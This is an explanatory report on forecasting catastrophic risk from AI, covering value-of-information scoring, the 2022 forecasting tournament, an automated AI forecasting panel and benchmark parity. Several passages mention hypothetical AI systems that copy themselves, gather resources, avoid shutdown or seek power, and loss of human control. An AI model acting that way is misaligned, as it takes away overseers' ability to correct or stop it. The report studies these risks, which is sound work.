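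For each question, eight superforecasters then estimated the probability that the event would happen, the probability of extinction if it did, and the probability of extinction if it didn't. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the question's "value of information", or how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief. A question about an event that would greatly change someone's belief still has little value if the event almost certainly won't happen.

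A standard way to measure the change uses entropy, which is highest when a probability is 50 percent and zero when the answer is known:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

The value of a question is the entropy of the forecaster's present probability of the catastrophe minus the average entropy they expect after learning the answer. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would bring the entropy to zero, so the most a question can be worth is the present entropy. Dividing a question's value by the present entropy gives its share of that maximum. The table applies this calculation to two sets of figures from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

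| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Probability of the event | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of catastrophe if the event happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Entropy now | 0.562 | 0.056 |
| Average entropy afterwards | 0.533 | 0.051 |
| Share of maximum value | 5% | 9% |

The worried forecaster's question is about good news, such as a breakthrough in alignment, and the sceptic's is about bad news that would more than triple their estimate. Both questions would be among the better ones that researchers have found, but each would be worth less than a tenth as much as the oracle's answer.

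McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had drawn the most forecasters on two popular websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The table lists the five best questions and two of the popular ones.

| Question | Average share of maximum value |
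|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's money, votes or freedom of movement | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable or destroy an AI that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
| Popular: a major effort to align superintelligence succeeds | 0.28% |
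| Popular: machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |

Matching human intelligence scores low because people already expect it, so seeing it happen can't change their minds much. The low score is a useful warning, because so much of the public argument about AI risk is about that milestone.

These scores come from eight people making quick judgements about unlikely events, and all eight were fairly sceptical about extinction. The worried experts put more value on questions about alignment. More fundamentally, the scores measure only how much people expect to change their minds. Someone who says in 2023 that a deadly AI accident would triple their estimate may find reasons to discount the accident if one happens. The researchers plan to check this as the questions resolve, starting in 2030.

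### Why near-term answers may not close the gap

In the follow-up to the 2022 tournament, described earlier, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would narrow the disagreement between the worried and sceptical groups of 11. The groups spent eight weeks searching for events, mostly before 2030, that would change their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' ended at 0.12 percent. Some of that movement came from outside the debate, as three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

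One of the best questions in the study was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one worried and one sceptical participant, the answer should narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5 percent.

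Better questions might narrow the gap somewhat more, but mathematically, a question can narrow it on average only if the two sides expect different answers. Suppose both sides give METR's discovery an even chance. The worried person, now at 20 percent, would go to 30 if it happened and 10 if it didn't. The sceptic, now at 0.12 percent, would go to 0.2 or 0.04. The gap would be either 29.8 or 9.96 points, which average to 19.88, the same as today.

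Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had often agreed about short-term AI developments, so there was little disagreement for near-term questions to settle. The camps in the follow-up differed much more about later events. Worried participants gave a median date of 2045 for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while sceptics gave 2450. The Forecasting Research Institute said in its summary of the project that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

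The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power. Near-term economic effects mattered little to either. One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. It may be sensible to learn from trusted colleagues in this way, but nobody in a group will change their mind if everyone is waiting for the others to do so first.

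### How the 2022 forecasters have done so far

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute checked the answers. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
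|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results are much stronger evidence about the forecasters than a quiet decade would be. If the questions were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they aren't independent, since a single underestimate of the pace of AI would produce all four errors. If we count them as one surprise of average size, they favour the experts by a little under 3 to 1, which is still more than the 2 to 1 from three quiet years against a 50% forecast.

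*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH in an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

The experts' higher estimates of extinction do not necessarily deserve more trust, because the experts did worse on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the true figure was $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, yet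 the AI experts' median for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. These results fit the finding, mentioned earlier, that accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to views on long-run risk.

Part of the reason may be that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so forecasts of little change scored well. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. In the follow-up project, the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group argued that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Results from questions that favour "no change" forecasts can't settle whether AI will be an exception to slow change.

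One reader of the institute's summary suggested that the worried group relies on long theoretical arguments because it is predicting a break with precedent, which no list of past cases could support. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

More questions resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. It is more likely that he won't, and that result will again be less informative, because it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

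### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

Human panels answer slowly and get tired. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which puts the questions to AI models instead, every week. The panel consists of the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many AI benchmarks, with no more than one from each model family (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). At the launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model runs its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

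The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

| Deadline | AI-caused catastrophe, AIRO | AI-caused catastrophe, human experts | Catastrophe from any cause, AIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% |
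| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% |

The experts are members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, who answered a similar question in May and June. AIRO's figures imply that the annual risk will soon rise steeply, from 0.01 percent in the first year to an average of about 0.14 percent from then until the end of 2030. If no catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, and nothing else changes, the forecast for 2050 should therefore fall only from 6 percent to 5.6 percent.

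For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6 percent. The middle two forecasts average 6 percent and neither exceeds 7.5, so both must be at least 4.5. Three of the models therefore roughly agree, and Opus 5 is well below them. With so few forecasters, changing the panel can move the median even if nothing in the world has changed. For example, if the four forecasts were 1.5, 5, 7 and 7.5 percent, replacing the highest with a new model's forecast of 2 percent would lower the median from 6 to 3.5 percent. An analyst who sees the median jump should check whether the panel has changed.

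AIRO also includes a conditional question that should resolve quickly. The models forecast the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, and their median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, estimates of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 across the panel, which would raise an estimate of 0.47 percent to about 0.67 percent. Once the March score is known, readers can use these conditional forecasts to judge roughly how it would change the models' estimates.

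Agreement among AI models is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who worked separately. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. The median was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. When AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Kauk doubts that the models answered independently. They had no web access, but 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and their training data probably included published polls.

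AIRO's models can look up such figures, including those from the institute's own expert panel. Their estimate for 2050 is three times the experts', so they haven't simply copied those figures. But all four models come from two companies, and they may share sources and tendencies that push their estimates in the same direction.

### Parity on short questions

The main argument for taking AIRO seriously is that AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which scores forecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from regularly updated figures, such as share prices, and market questions come from prediction sites. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend in 2025's results and projected overall parity in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from January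 2026 to November 2027. AI systems reached parity in July, and the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and seldom updated them. The first sample of superforecasters and the latest models answered none of the same questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. But a contest with new human forecasts gives nearly the same result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems in the summer of 2026 by an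 average of 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to be statistically significant. The lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

Good Judgment's complaint about the questions matters more for AIRO. Its examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can use long records for both. The systems also saw the current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no forecaster on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, reliably beat the price it was given. A forecaster can do well on such questions by staying close to the price, which isn't possible for extinction because no market could pay the winners.

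Even if the models matched superforecasters exactly, they would be only as trustworthy as superforecasters, whose accuracy on short-range questions has shown no clear relation to their views on long-run risk. A system enters ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after submission, so its first scores in that ranking cover events no more than about seven weeks away. Those scores are a reason to trust AIRO's forecast of the capabilities index next March, and some reason to trust its forecasts of cyberattacks over the next year. For forecasts about 2050, they mainly show that the models can collect evidence and avoid careless mistakes. A forecaster needs those skills at any range, but can have them without having a theory of how advanced AI will behave.

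### Whether small harms predict large ones

AIRO also forecasts smaller harms from cyber incidents, misaligned AI and human-caused epidemics. For each, the models estimate the chance that total damage will pass each of several thresholds, one of which is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. A costly cyberattack could therefore cross that threshold without killing anyone. The lower thresholds will resolve more often than the highest one, so the institute will have forecasts to score.

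The asteroid estimates mentioned earlier work because the same process produces small and large impacts. Small and large AI disasters may have different causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel most often expected smaller disasters to come from a cyberattack or an infrastructure error. When Kauk asked AI models for the most likely cause of extinction or disempowerment, 88 percent of the answers were loss of control over AI. People might lose control of a superintelligent system even in a world with few cyberattacks, so a good record of forecasting cyberattacks is weak evidence of being able to forecast loss of control.

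Even if one process did produce harms of every size, extrapolating from small harms to large ones would depend heavily on how fast the probability is assumed to fall as deaths increase. The expert panel gave an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage a 62 percent chance by 2050. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would cause about 820 million deaths, 16 million times as many as 50. If the chance halves with every tenfold increase in deaths, the catastrophe has a probability of about 0.4 percent. If the chance falls by 90 percent each time, the probability is about 4 in 100 million. The experts' 2 percent forecast for the catastrophe implies a fall of a little over a third at each step. All three rates are consistent with the 62 percent forecast for the smaller event, and decades of small accidents might not be enough to determine which rate holds for the largest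 events.

Forecasts of smaller harms can also be hard to test quickly, because those harms can be rare too. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Ten years without such an epidemic would be only 1.13 times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one. The ability is much easier to observe, because anyone with access to the model can test for it.

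After a serious AI accident, forecasters may not know whether to raise or lower their risk estimates. The accident shows that AI can do great damage, but it may also frighten governments into acting. Suppose a forecaster at 10 percent would move to 25 percent after a deadly accident if governments did little, and to 5 percent if they responded well. If both responses are equally likely, the forecaster should move to 15 percent on learning of the accident alone. Learning how governments responded then moves the estimate by 10 points, twice as far as the accident did. An organiser who writes questions about smaller harms should therefore ask about the response too, as McCaslin and colleagues did in the question that scored highest.
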